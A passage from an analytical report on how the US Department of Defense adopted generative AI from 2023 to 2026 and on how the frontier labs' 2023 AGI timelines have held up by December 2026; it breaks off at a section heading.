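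The task force was to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the Department. Its five objectives were to speed up promising projects, connect separate research efforts, assess what the technology would mean for areas such as training and equipment, educate staff, and coordinate with outside organisations such as companies and universities. A CDAO directorate chaired the task force, which could advise policymaking bodies but not make policy itself.

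CDAO invited prospective users across the Department and the rest of the federal government to submit possible uses of generative AI to the task force. Captain Lugo, speaking for the task force, said this would help reduce duplication. The submissions also let a single office see which separate needs the same model might meet. The strategy had not provided for this.

Martell described how he might sort the uses by risk, though he stressed that he was not setting policy. First drafts of text or computer code could be low-risk, because a person would edit the text and the programmer would have to compile the code, which means converting it into a form that a computer can run. Looking up information might also qualify if users could check the facts. What these tasks have in common is that checking is cheap:

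time saved = time to do the job by hand − time to instruct the model − time to check and correct its work

Suppose an officer needs three hours to write a routine report. With a model, the officer might spend ten minutes on instructions and 50 on corrections, saving two hours. But to check a model's estimate of where an enemy unit will be tomorrow, an analyst may have to redo the whole estimate, in which case the model saves no time.

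Martell's code example is weaker than he made it sound. Compiling catches some mistakes, but a program can compile and still send a shipment to the wrong port. His test also measures only how easily someone can catch an error and leaves out how much harm an uncaught error does, which also affects risk.

When the task force finished, CDAO sorted the uses into 15 areas under two headings, according to DefenseScoop. The headings were warfighting, which included command and control, and management, which included finance and health records. CDAO did not publish a scale of risk. Grouping uses by function helps with buying software but is a poor guide to danger, because "command and control" could cover both meeting minutes and advice on a missile strike.

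CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reports four findings. Opportunities were widespread, but units had to experiment to find them. The models had serious limits, including invented answers (hallucinations), security weaknesses, and reasoning that nobody could explain, though these limits were "changing rapidly". Adoption depended on skilled people and on computing power, which even the most advanced trials lacked. The Department's rules made buying equipment and approving software too slow.

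The four problems that the task force found in its 16 months of work concerned reliability, supply and procedure, not the models' generality. It recommended more trials, provisional security approvals for language models on the main commercial clouds, and licences for frontier models. It also advised the Department to do its own research only where commercial products fell short of military needs. CDAO became responsible for tracking advances in generative AI and in ways of testing it. This was close to the monitoring that the strategy lacked, but its purpose was to find fixes for known faults, and nobody was required to reconsider the Department's plans if the models became much more capable.

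The Department already had its own chatbots by then. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built NIPRGPT for unclassified work, and Central Command had put a version on its secret network. Collen Roller, who helped build NIPRGPT, said in October 2024 that senior leaders feared hallucinations, while many users gave it "basic toil-reduction tasks". Both groups were probably right, because the leaders were asking whether they could rely on its facts and the users mostly wanted help with routine work.

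### The Rapid Capabilities Cell and the frontier contracts

On 11 December 2024 Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, closed Task Force Lima and announced the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. AFCEA reported that the cell had $100 million from the 2024 and 2025 budgets. CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

The cell was to run trials in the task force's 15 areas, on the assumption that general-purpose models would help with most kinds of work but that the Department had to find out where. It had no deadlines for putting the results into use. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* compares the cell with an earlier command-and-control project that took around 12 months to go from experiment to deployment.

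Donald Trump's second administration kept the cell after taking office in January 2025. That June, according to MeriTalk, the cell's acting director, Jonathan Elliott, said its mission was to make sure the Department did not lag behind industry in using generative AI.

On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Actual spending may be far below the combined limit of $800 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", so the Department was now assuming that a model could carry out tasks in addition to advising the people doing them.

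CDAO said in the same announcement that it was giving combatant commands and other headquarters access to many of the latest models "for general purpose use". Less than two years earlier, Martell had told Congress that each use of AI had its own algorithms and training data.

### GenAI.mil

The Department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. Google Cloud (2025) said the platform was intended for 3 million civilian and military personnel. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credits the Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the previous administration had created.

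Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed everyone in the Department to say that he expected them to log in and use the AI system immediately, and that AI "should be your teammate". The Department offered free training but did not ask offices to prepare data or describe a use first. It assumed that a general-purpose model would be useful without adaptation to almost anyone with a desk job.

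The Department addressed hallucinations partly by technical means. Gemini can search for relevant documents or web pages and use them in its reply, which the Department said "dramatically reduces" the risk, though it gave no figure. The platform was also approved for sensitive unclassified information, but that approval concerns data protection and is unrelated to whether its answers are true.

CDAO had counted more than 1.6 million GenAI.mil users by June 2026, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the count at almost 1.7 million at the start of July. Later figures come from officials' remarks and conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used generative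 AI nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol may have been repeating the July figure.

Mazol said that only about 80,000 people in the Department were using generative AI when the administration took office. The figure of 1.7 million is about twenty times higher, but it includes anyone who tried the platform once. The half million regular users are probably a fairer comparison and suggest a sixfold rise, which is still very fast for an organisation of this size.

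ChatGPT and Grok became available on the platform on 31 August 2026. Lopez points out that staff could now get a second and third opinion. Agreement between the models is less reassuring than it would be if their errors were independent, because developers train them on much of the same public text and they share some mistakes. If three models each gave a wrong answer one time in ten, independently, all three would be wrong on only one question in a thousand. Shared mistakes raise that rate.

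Officials had said in December that ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon join Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal. ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to join. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Department's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued three memos on 9 January 2026, including a new AI strategy, and gave a speech about his plans on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy consists mainly of a list of seven projects and orders on access to data.

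Two of the seven projects are for office work. GenAI.mil was to reach all three million staff at every level of classification, and the other project builds agents for routine business. Two are for intelligence, including one meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The other three are for combat. One pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting, another improves simulations, and the third, Agent Network, develops agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project has a single leader, reports monthly and had six months to give its first demonstration. The public memo includes no overall budget. Hegseth planned to use existing programmes, money from a 2025 budget law and a reserve fund.

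The Department of War was much more open about its expectations of AI than CDAO had been in 2023. Hegseth wrote that frontier models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and that the Department could not work with models that were months old. He expected AI to redefine "the character of military affairs over the next decade". This forecast is about war rather than what AI will be able to do, but it includes a timeframe, which neither the 2018 nor the 2023 strategy did.

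He also rejected fitting AI into existing work. Staff were to imagine how they would have designed their procedures if current AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild them. The memo never mentions AGI, and the exercise is about current AI. The memo does allow for general capability in one respect, because the 30-day rule for new models would push CDAO to deploy a system that could do most headquarters desk work if one went on sale. But it contains no instruction to stop and reconsider who should approve a decision once such a system is in use.

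The largest break with 2023 concerned safety. The Department of Defense reported that Hicks had said at the launch that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", and Horowitz said much the same about weapons. On this view, there is little to gain by giving up safety, because it is part of what makes a system work. Hegseth treated safety and speed as a trade-off and chose speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where the Department had to remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

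His argument is persuasive for office work, because a bad draft wastes only a few minutes, far less than every employee would lose by going a year without help. But the memo applies the same rule to kill chains, where the argument is much weaker because mistakes can't be undone.

ChatGPT's late arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that testing still took time. OpenAI had expected it in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It came eight weeks later, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The delay is not direct evidence that the 30-day rule failed, because approving a new supplier's product takes more work than updating an old one.

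### Better models or new leaders?

The new leadership claims most of the credit, as incoming officials have an obvious reason to do. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of CDAO, said in January 2026 that the Department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media. Mazol likewise contrasted GenAI.mil with the "homebrew, bespoke models" that he and his colleagues found on arrival.

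The move towards commercial general-purpose models began before the administration changed, under the officials who had been sceptical in 2023. A month before the change, Task Force Lima recommended licences for frontier models and a preference for commercial products. Plumb had already funded the cell that later launched GenAI.mil. The most likely reason for the move is that models were improving. METR's time horizons show how quickly they improved, but the Department has not published a comparable test on its own work.

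| Judgment in 2023 | Position in 2026 | Likeliest cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Each use of AI needs its own model and training data | The same few models serve every office | Better models |
| Language models may suit low-risk drafting and coding | Half a million people use them almost daily | Better models, then new leaders who opened them to everyone |
| Operational systems must first meet five ethical principles | The January memo names speed of updates and "objectivity" as main criteria for buying models | New leaders |
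| An unsafe system is an ineffective one | Delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment | New leaders |
| AI is not an arms race | "Speed wins" | New leaders |

The second row is the hardest to divide. Plumb's cell, with $100 million and no deadlines, would probably have reached far fewer people by 2026 than a secretary who ordered everyone to log in. But half a million people would not have kept using a tool that didn't help them just because they were ordered to.

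The last three rows are easier because they concern values and strategy, questions that improving the models doesn't resolve. Martell thought the arms-race comparison was flawed because nuclear weapons were one technology and AI was many. His objection lost some force as single models took over more tasks, but leaders still have to choose how much risk to accept to stay ahead. Graham reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI official answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

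That official, Cameron Stanley, said the same week that AI was going into everything and "that scares me", mainly because neither the Department nor industry had enough computing power. Task Force Lima had given the same warning in 2024. Stanley wanted the Department to choose models of the right size for each use to cut the cost of running them. Martell had also wanted the Department to decide case by case, but because he didn't trust the models' answers.

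## What timelines did frontier labs state in 2023, and how have they held up?

CDAO chose not to forecast what AI would be able to do, but between March and October 2023, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly when AI might match or surpass people. Their dates range from 2025 to 2033. Most of the statements are hedged, few refer to the same milestone, and only the earliest dates have passed.

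### Who said what

The most common timeline was a decade. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within ten years. In a footnote, it judged that the public evidence supported "a greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI in that time. It also warned that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

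Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a conference on 2 May that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). He also expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years".

On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable" in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Six weeks later, Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, "could arrive this decade". They gave themselves four years to work out how to control it.

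Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the shortest timelines. On 25 July, he told a Senate subcommittee that in two to three years AI might "facilitate extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines" (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He warned that, without safeguards, AI might also enable many more people to mount a large biological attack over the same period. Two weeks later he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years an hour's talk with a model might be like talking to "a generally well educated human".

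Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, was the only one to give both a year and a probability. In an interview with Patel on 26 October, a week before the Pentagon launched its strategy, he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent (*Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*).

Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disagreed with much of this. At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on 19 September 2023, he imagined human-level AI arriving "a decade or two from now" (*Open Hearing*, 2024).

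| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Milestone | Horizon | Implied date | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Anthropic | Human level or better at most intellectual tasks | The next decade | By March 2033 | Company |
| 2 May | Hassabis, in Bove | AGI | A few years, maybe a decade | About 2026 to 2033 | Personal |
| 22 May | OpenAI | Better than experts in most domains | Ten years | By May 2033 | Company |
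| 5 July | OpenAI | Superintelligence | This decade | By the end of 2029 | Company |
| 25 July | Amodei | Extraordinary insights in many sciences | 2 to 3 years | July 2025 to July 2026 | Company, through its chief executive |
| 8 August | Amodei, to Patel | Like an educated person for an hour | 2 or 3 years | August 2025 to August 2026 | Personal |
| 19 September | LeCun, to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Human-level intelligence | A decade or two | 2033 to 2043 | Personal |
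| 26 October | Legg, to Patel | AGI | By 2028 | By the end of 2028 | Personal |

The first three statements were public before the Department cleared the text of its strategy on 27 June.

In December, Kaplan (2023) told senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that AI's impact might begin to rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions "perhaps in the coming decade". Anthropic had used almost the same words in March. Because the decade is counted from the date of each statement, its end moved from March to December 2033 without any change to the forecast.

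### How the labs arrived at their dates

The labs mostly extrapolated from growth in computing power. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 took about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected training computation to grow by another factor of about 1,000 over the following five years.

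Performance under scaling laws depends on how many times computation multiplies, so it makes sense to compare the three steps by their logarithms:

GPT-2 to GPT-3: log₁₀ 250 ≈ 2.4

GPT-3 to the best models of 2023: log₁₀ 50 ≈ 1.7

The next five years: log₁₀ 1,000 = 3

On this scale, the coming step was about a quarter larger than the first step and three-quarters larger than the second. Many people at Anthropic felt that such a jump could produce human-level performance across most tasks. The company acknowledged that this judgment was intuitive and that its staff disagreed mainly about how much ability the extra computation would add.

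Amodei gave senators a rougher version. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year. Speed doubled every one to two years, which is a factor of 1.4 to 2 a year, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together these give

slowest: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

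fastest: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

Over his horizon of two to three years, the total increase ranges from 32 times (two years at the slowest rate) to 8,000 times (three years at the fastest). Amodei called progress predictable. Its direction was, but his own figures left its size uncertain by a factor of 250, and they don't measure whether a model can do useful biology. He was more careful with Patel, telling him that one can roughly predict the scaling laws but that particular abilities are much harder to predict.

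Legg's forecast was much older. He told Patel that he formed it around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and that anyone who found algorithms able to use them would benefit. He expected that some time in the 2020s, people would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

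In 2011 Legg published his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mode, the single likeliest year, was 2025 and its mean was 2028. The year with even odds lies between them. Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean 17, so

σ² = ⅔ × ln(17 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.13

median = 14 × e^0.13 ≈ 16 years, or about 2027

where σ² measures how spread out the distribution is. By October 2023 his even-odds date had therefore moved by about a year in twelve years. This could mean that he had been right early, or that he wasn't very responsive to evidence. It does make one common suspicion less plausible in his case, which is that the labs invented short timelines to sell chatbots.

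### LeCun's dissent

LeCun testified five days after Martell had described AI to the House as a set of separate uses. Senator John Cornyn asked why AI, which dates from the 1950s, had suddenly become the only thing anyone talked about. LeCun replied that researchers had repeatedly thought a new idea would lead to machines as intelligent as people, but each idea had solved some problems without reaching human-level intelligence. He thought the same was true of language models, which handled language fluently but were "very far from having human intelligence".

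His main evidence was how inefficiently machines learn. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that nobody knew how to train a machine as efficiently as people and animals learn, and that this was why there were no self-driving cars and no domestic robots that could clear a table and fill a dishwasher.

He said of language models, "You don't want to use them for defense applications because they can't plan." They could recall and adapt plans from their training data, but he considered that closer to memory than to planning. Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University, called this the panel's first major disagreement. He argued that much of good military planning consists of drawing on existing knowledge to define the problem, and that even basic language models could already help with that.

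Of the prominent AI researchers who testified that year, LeCun's view was closest to CDAO's assumptions. He described the models released so far as infrastructure that was not very useful until somebody customised it for a specific application. CDAO had likewise assumed that putting AI to a new use required an expert.

But he disagreed with the labs more about method than about dates. He offered "a decade or two" as an illustration and added that the number might be wrong. The early end of that range is 2033, which is also the last year in Anthropic's and OpenAI's ten-year statements. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told the Senate in July that he and his fellow 2018 Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence. Researchers had previously thought this was decades or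 even centuries away.

LeCun, Amodei and Legg disagreed about whether language models could reach human-level ability. LeCun expected that systems able to plan would "probably" arrive over the next decade, and that they would be very different from models that produce one word after another. Amodei thought that existing methods would keep working, and that teaching models to carry out longer tasks wouldn't need much more computing power. Legg's view was somewhere between the two. He told Patel that models needed a new kind of memory, for learning specific facts quickly and keeping them, and that real creativity would require them to search through possibilities, but he saw no big obstacles to adding either.

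### Why the dates cannot be averaged

Averaging the three labs' seven statements would be meaningless because they describe different milestones. The latest years they allow are 2033, 2033, 2033, 2029, 2026, 2026 and 2028. These average a little under 2030, but no lab had predicted anything for 2030. A survey avoids the problem of differing milestones by asking everyone the same question.

The milestones cannot be ranked by difficulty. Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. He would call a machine AGI if it passed a broad set of tests and people could not then find an ordinary mental task at which it failed, even after a real effort. OpenAI's milestone in May was for AI to outperform experts, but only in most domains.

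An AI that diagnoses illnesses, drafts contracts and writes software better than specialists, but can't remember what a colleague told it the day before, might pass OpenAI's test but would fail Legg's. An AI that can do everything an average office worker can, but nothing better, would pass only Legg's. Using the word "AGI" doesn't remove the difference, since OpenAI's own definition, "generally smarter than humans", is stricter than Legg's.

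Amodei told Patel that he had once pictured intelligence as a line on which the village idiot and Einstein stand close together, so that AI would pass through the human range quickly. He had come to doubt that intelligence fits on a single scale. The human range had turned out to be wide, and models entered it at different times for different skills. In 2023 they were better than most people at writing a page without the letter E, but they made silly mistakes in simple mathematical proofs.

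The statements also differ in how much their authors committed to. "Could" and "conceivable" are compatible with any probability above zero. Anthropic committed itself to more than 10 per cent and Legg to 50. OpenAI's two statements show what goes wrong if one reads such words as best guesses. Superintelligence is at least as hard to achieve as AI that outperforms experts in most domains, so for any date,

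P(superintelligence by then) ≤ P(better than experts in most domains by then)

Yet OpenAI gave superintelligence the earlier date, the end of 2029 rather than May 2033. The two dates are consistent as statements of what could happen, because anything that could happen by 2029 could also happen by 2033, but they would contradict each other as best guesses. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had chosen the harder target because it was very uncertain about the pace of progress.

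Some forecasts were conditional. Amodei assumed that neither companies nor governments would slow development for safety reasons, and Legg assumed in his 2011 forecast that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

### Turning a phrase into years

On 2 May 2023, Hassabis said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". If "a few" means three to five, the first part of his estimate covers May 2026 to May 2028. "Within a decade" extends the range to May 2033.

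If "a few" years means two, the range starts in 2025. The 2033 end isn't firm, because "could" and "maybe" allow for AGI arriving later or never. The remark shows only that Hassabis considered arrival in those years a serious possibility. He didn't give a most likely year, so the midpoint of the range is not his forecast.

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he said DeepMind was "dead on track" to possibly build AGI in five to ten years, which gives 2030 to 2035. That range started four years later and ended two years later than the one he had implied in 2023, so "on track" was generous. By October 2026, he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That gives late 2028 to late 2029, well inside his 2023 range.

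Hassabis also sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test. Someone using Legg's 2023 definition could accept the same evidence about AI's progress as Hassabis and still give an earlier date.

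### The score in December 2026

None of the labs' statements about capability has clearly proved wrong, partly because AI has advanced very quickly and partly because the statements allowed for such a wide range of outcomes.

| Claim | Latest date | Score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to Patel: like an educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Met | He asked for conversation, which is easier than doing a job |
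| Amodei: extraordinary insights in many sciences | July 2026 | Too vague, but close in mathematics | "May", and how many disciplines count as "many" |
| Hassabis in Bove: very general systems in a few years | About 2028 | Met | "Very general" sets no threshold |
| Legg to Patel: even odds of AGI | End of 2028 | Not yet due | Whether AGI means typical or exceptional human ability |
| OpenAI: superintelligence could arrive | End of 2029 | Not yet due | "Could" cannot fail |
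| Anthropic: human level at most intellectual tasks | March 2033 | Not yet due | Which tasks one counts |
| Hassabis in Bove: AGI | May 2033 | Not yet due | "Could" and "maybe" |
| OpenAI: better than experts in most domains | May 2033 | Not yet due | "Conceivable", and which domains one counts |
| LeCun to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence: human-level intelligence | 2043 | Not yet due | He said the number might be wrong |

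Amodei's claim about conversation is the clearest success. He described no formal test, but the indirect evidence is strong. By early 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, as METR measures it, and such a model can keep up an educated conversation for an hour. The claim was also at real risk of failing. In August 2023 Amodei thought Anthropic's own model was like an intern in most areas, and he would have been wrong if progress had stopped there.

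His prediction would have scored differently if he had said that AI could do an educated person's job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the best model still fell short on most projects.

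Amodei had anticipated this gap when Patel asked why a machine that could pass for an educated person wouldn't transform the economy. One reason he gave was that being better than the average person at everything isn't enough when an employer needs someone as good as its best experts. The other was that organisations take time to work out how to fit a new tool into their work.

The best-known evidence for his claim about science came on 8 September 2026, about six weeks after the claim's 25 July deadline, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan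 Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had done, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In October an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

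Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way, but that doesn't count against Amodei, who had said only that AI might "facilitate" insights. The date is a slightly bigger problem, because the first of these three proofs came about six weeks after his deadline. The biggest problem is that all three results are in mathematics or theoretical computer science, where a computer can check every step of an answer. They don't show that AI has brought comparable insights to chemistry or engineering, where somebody has to run the experiment.

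When Patel interviewed Amodei again three years after their first conversation, Amodei thought the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a wide margin for forecasts that looked two or three years ahead, though he was talking about the overall trend. He doubted he would have predicted how much of the progress would be in writing code.

Public evidence can't show whether his warning about biological attacks was right. He said there was a substantial risk that AI could supply the missing knowledge if nobody added safeguards, but Anthropic had already begun to add them, so that condition no longer held. The absence of an attack would not refute him either, because he was describing what AI might enable and not predicting that anyone would use it.

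### The claims that are not yet due

Two of the ten-year claims compare AI with people across many kinds of work. The freelance results are below one half, so by that measure AI does not yet match professionals at most tasks. But freelance projects are not a random sample of intellectual work, and in mathematics AI has already done what no expert could. Critics and defenders of the labs could therefore each choose domains that support their view.

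The other half of OpenAI's claim in May, that AI would do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations, is even more open to interpretation. Suppose a billion people each save two minutes of work a week by using AI. Over a year they save

1 billion × 2 minutes × 52 weeks ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 billion hours

which is roughly what a million full-time employees work. If OpenAI meant all the world's AI systems together, AI may already have passed this bar. If it meant a single system that could do the work of such a corporation by itself, no public evidence suggests that one exists.

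Superintelligence by the end of 2029 would require much faster progress, and there is some evidence that progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had written in March 2023 that such feedback might make the transition to advanced AI "especially swift", and Amodei had described models gradually taking over the work of improving models. METR's finding covers only one company and well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding makes OpenAI's date more plausible, but it does not show that progress on such tasks leads to superintelligence.

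OpenAI's plan for controlling superintelligence has held up worse than its timeline. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, but disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. After Pachocki's warning about unsolved alignment, the target looks the most likely of the 2023 commitments to be missed.

LeCun's date is the furthest away, but some of his evidence is already out of date. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), although California barred them from freeways in November. His advice against using language models for defence because they couldn't plan was reasonable for the models of 2023. The Pentagon's leaders evidently no longer accept it, since their Agent Network project covers campaign planning, though the project's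 existence doesn't prove that the agents plan well.

Whether LeCun was right about method depends on what counts as a new method. Today's leading systems were developed from language models, contrary to what he expected. But their developers also train them to reason at length before they answer, and he could say this is part of what he thought was missing.

Wording matters most in Legg's forecast. He later divided AGI into levels, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, which is very close to what he called AGI in 2023. "Full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. His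 2023 forecast will therefore probably be called a miss if it is judged by the fuller definition, but it may not be if it is judged by the one he gave at the time.

AI has not followed the order Legg expected. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, surely an exceptional achievement, while Legg still considered minimal AGI to be in the future. The freelance results don't settle whether he is right that minimal AGI is still ahead, because most people couldn't do a professional's project either. His test would be to look for ordinary mental tasks that AI still fails.

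Legg has nevertheless become more confident. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). That deadline is also a year earlier than the one he gave in 2023. He joked then that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so he must have meant the end of 2028.

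Even then, a single result will not prove a 50 per cent forecast right or wrong. It can only favour one forecaster over another. Take an imaginary sceptic who in 2023 gave AGI by the end of 2028 a chance of 5 per cent:

if it arrives: 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 to 1 in Legg's favour

if it does not: 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 to 1 in the sceptic's favour

If AGI arrives by the date Legg predicted, that will be strong evidence that he understood the technology better than the sceptic did, whereas a miss would only slightly favour the sceptic.

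## Was the gap between the strategy and the labs reasonable on the evidence of 2023?

In 2023, the frontier labs gave dates for general capability. Shane Legg, for example, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. CDAO's strategy gave no date, which is different from predicting a late one, so the comparison has to be about planning rather than forecasts. Was the evidence strong enough that a plan for adopting AI should have allowed for general capability, and if so, how?

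CDAO could have planned for more general AI without giving a date, by describing what such AI would change or naming an event that would make it reopen the plan. Giving no date was reasonable on the evidence of the time. It is harder to defend making no provision at all, because AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had already given machines about a one in ten chance of outperforming people at every task by 2029.

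### What the labs had said by June

The ten-year statements from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis's remark about AGI, were already public when the Department cleared the strategy's text on 27 June 2023. OpenAI's forecast about superintelligence, Dario Amodei's two forecasts and Legg's were bolder, and came between the clearance and the strategy's release on 2 November. Kaplan's forecast followed in December.

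The gap was therefore smaller in June than it looked in November. Of the early statements, only Anthropic's included a probability, a greater than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within the decade. An official could have accepted that estimate and still thought such AI would probably not arrive by 2033. Legg gave even odds, which left much less room for doubt, but he did so four months after the strategy was cleared.

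### What senators heard in April

On 19 April 2023, ten weeks before the Department cleared the text, the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI for defence. The transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is a useful guide to what informed people in the field thought worth raising. None of the witnesses mentioned AGI in their spoken testimony.

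Senator Mike Rounds, a pilot, came closest to the subject. He said that an autopilot flies a course a person has set, and suggested that AI would also decide where to go and how to get there. He asked the witnesses to criticise the comparison. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, thought Rounds was right "at the limit" but that AI would have to prove itself first. He said that for now "these are tools, not agents", although they could become agents. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, called them co-pilots in training. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, expected a human to stay in the aircraft for a considerable time.

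The hearing also covered more general AI systems. Senator Joe Manchin opened it by citing ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E as signs that AI would be a "game changer" for the Department. To illustrate what was new about such systems, Lospinoso said that older AI could tell a water bottle from a cup of coffee, while the new models could suggest interesting flavours to put in the bottle. Senator Gary Peters compared AI's effects with those of the industrial revolution and thought they might arrive in less than a decade instead of 150 years.

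CDAO's emphasis on data had support too. Lospinoso said that most major weapons systems were not ready for AI, because the Department struggled to extract even their simplest data. Matheny recalled that the hard part of Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, had been cleaning data and getting networks to communicate. Sankar drew a different lesson from Maven. He said people had learned from the algorithms that the data were "garbage", and he urged the Department to improve its data and algorithms together rather than perfect the data first.

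Matheny also proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defence, to make companies report large training runs and models above a certain size. The government could write such a rule without predicting when powerful models would arrive, because the rule would take effect when somebody built one.

Judging by the hearing, CDAO's silence about AGI seems normal for defence circles that spring. The strategy's omission of general-purpose models seems less normal, since the senators and all three witnesses discussed those models.

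### What AI researchers expected

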